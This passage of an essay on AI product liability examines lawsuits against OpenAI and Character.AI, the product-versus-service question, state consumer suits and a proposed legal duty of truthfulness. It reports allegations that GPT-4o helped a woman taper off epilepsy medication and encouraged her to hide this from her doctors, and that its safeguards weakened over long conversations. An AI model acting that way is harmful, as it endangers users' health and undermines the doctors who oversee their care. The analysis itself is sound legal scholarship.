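The family also argues that the safeguards failed in ordinary use. OpenAI later published tests in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests but only 73.5% in longer conversations. The test with longer conversations may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew.

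Thubron reports that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Even if a court agrees, the family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI also disputes this, and in its filing, quoted by Futurism, it doubts whether any "cause" can be attributed to the event.

### The Bowen Wan case

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October 2026. Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who took medication for severe epilepsy. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech in job interviews and asked ChatGPT in January about reducing her dose.

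Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The *New York Times* reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern at least 158 times about reducing the drug. Her neurologist told the newspaper that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice.

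The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and defective design. It also alleges that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). That last claim concerns what ChatGPT did, regardless of how OpenAI described it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older model, that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

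A misuse defence looks weaker here than in the Raine case. Wan was asking about her own prescription, and OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court when that article appeared, so it may rely on other arguments.

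In its Model Spec, OpenAI treats the rule against reproducing copyrighted text as one that users can't override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. According to IBTimes UK, the family's lawyers also argue from this difference that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescription advice.

This is good evidence that OpenAI could write a firmer rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would have worked, since a model can fail to follow its instructions. A complete ban would also block useful answers, such as a warning that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. A narrower rule against personal schedules for stopping prescribed drugs would block fewer useful answers and still cover what Wan's parents allege.

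### Is a chatbot a product?

Several of these claims depend on whether a court treats ChatGPT as a product. If it does, the families can argue that the design was defective, sometimes without proving that OpenAI was negligent. If the court treats ChatGPT as a service that provides information, the families will usually have to prove negligence, and OpenAI may have stronger free-speech arguments.

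OpenAI took the second view in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, it told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families and survivors amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court on or shortly before 25 November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). These suits concern malicious use, so even a win for OpenAI might do little to settle cases like Wan's, in which the person who relied on the answers died.

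In an earlier Florida case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the app. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective.

A California judge made a similar distinction in a social media case, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains. After a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child, the companies argued that they were protected by free-speech law and by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the harm came from the platforms' design, not their content.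 Meta expects to win on appeal.

Design and content are harder to separate for chatbots than for social media. Instagram's endless feed works the same way whatever the posts contain, but ChatGPT's reply to Wan was content that the model's design produced. Section 230 may also protect AI companies less, because no other user wrote the reply.

No court had ruled on the Wan allegations when City News Service reported on them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge in San Francisco is handling the Raine suit together with 11 others. A ruling there on the misuse defence could therefore affect many families.

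State governments can avoid some of these difficulties by suing over misleading marketing, because such a claim doesn't require them to prove what caused a particular death. It depends more on the difference between what a company promises in its advertising and what it disclaims in its terms. Texas has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe while misleading people about the risks of relying on it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI replied to Texas that it continually improves ChatGPT's safeguards, and that states should set standards for the whole industry instead of one company. Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

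### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a duty that wouldn't depend on a chatbot's stated purpose. They worry more about *careless speech*, their term for confident answers with small errors, missing context or biased references, than about obvious fabrications. Each such answer may do little harm, but together they could gradually degrade what people know.

In European law, the researchers found mostly narrow duties to tell the truth, which bind certain professions or public bodies and rarely private companies. Their most promising precedent is a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Google's software had produced those words, much as a language model produces an answer.

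One proposal would give providers a duty to reduce careless speech, covering both general-purpose models and the commercial products built on them. Providers would have to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and draw on a wider range of sources. The main advantage of this duty over rules based on intended purpose is that a company couldn't escape it by adding a line of small print.

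Deciding what would count as a breach is difficult. No model answers every question correctly, so a duty never to be wrong would amount to a ban. A duty to take reasonable steps is more practical, and a regulator could partly test compliance, for example by checking whether a model abstains when it is likely to be wrong. But many questions have no agreed answer, and a regulator with power over what chatbots treat as true could abuse that power.

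A duty to tell the truth would also fail to cover some of the harm in these lawsuits. A schedule for reducing a drug can be dangerous without containing a false statement, and so can a reply that agrees with someone in despair. A duty of care would fit such advice better.

### When a narrow purpose protects people

Two sellers of dictation software could both exclude diagnosis from its stated purpose. One might remove the diagnostic function, tell hospitals about the exclusion before they buy, and contact any customer whose staff get around the restriction. The other might put the exclusion on page 14 of its terms but leave the function working and demonstrate it to hospital managers at trade fairs. The first seller would prevent most diagnostic use, while the second would mainly shift the blame for it to the hospital.

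The exclusion's effect also depends on who receives it. A hospital can read the terms, hire a lawyer, test the tool or buy another one. A 16-year-old can't do much in response to a clause about relying on output, and someone in a crisis may be least able to follow a warning. A court could therefore reasonably give an exclusion more weight against a company that ranks job applicants than against a teenager.

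Courts shouldn't ignore exclusions altogether. If they did, developers would have less reason to admit what their systems do badly, and cautious ones might block every question about health. That would hurt people who ask a chatbot because they can't reach or afford a doctor.

Holding developers responsible for foreseeable misuse is a good compromise for ordinary products, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A ladder maker can list the few ways people misuse ladders, whereas OpenAI can foresee almost any question, so foreseeability alone would make it responsible for nearly everything its users do. A court would also have to consider how serious the harm could be, what the company knew about it, and whether a workable safeguard would have prevented it without blocking much good advice.
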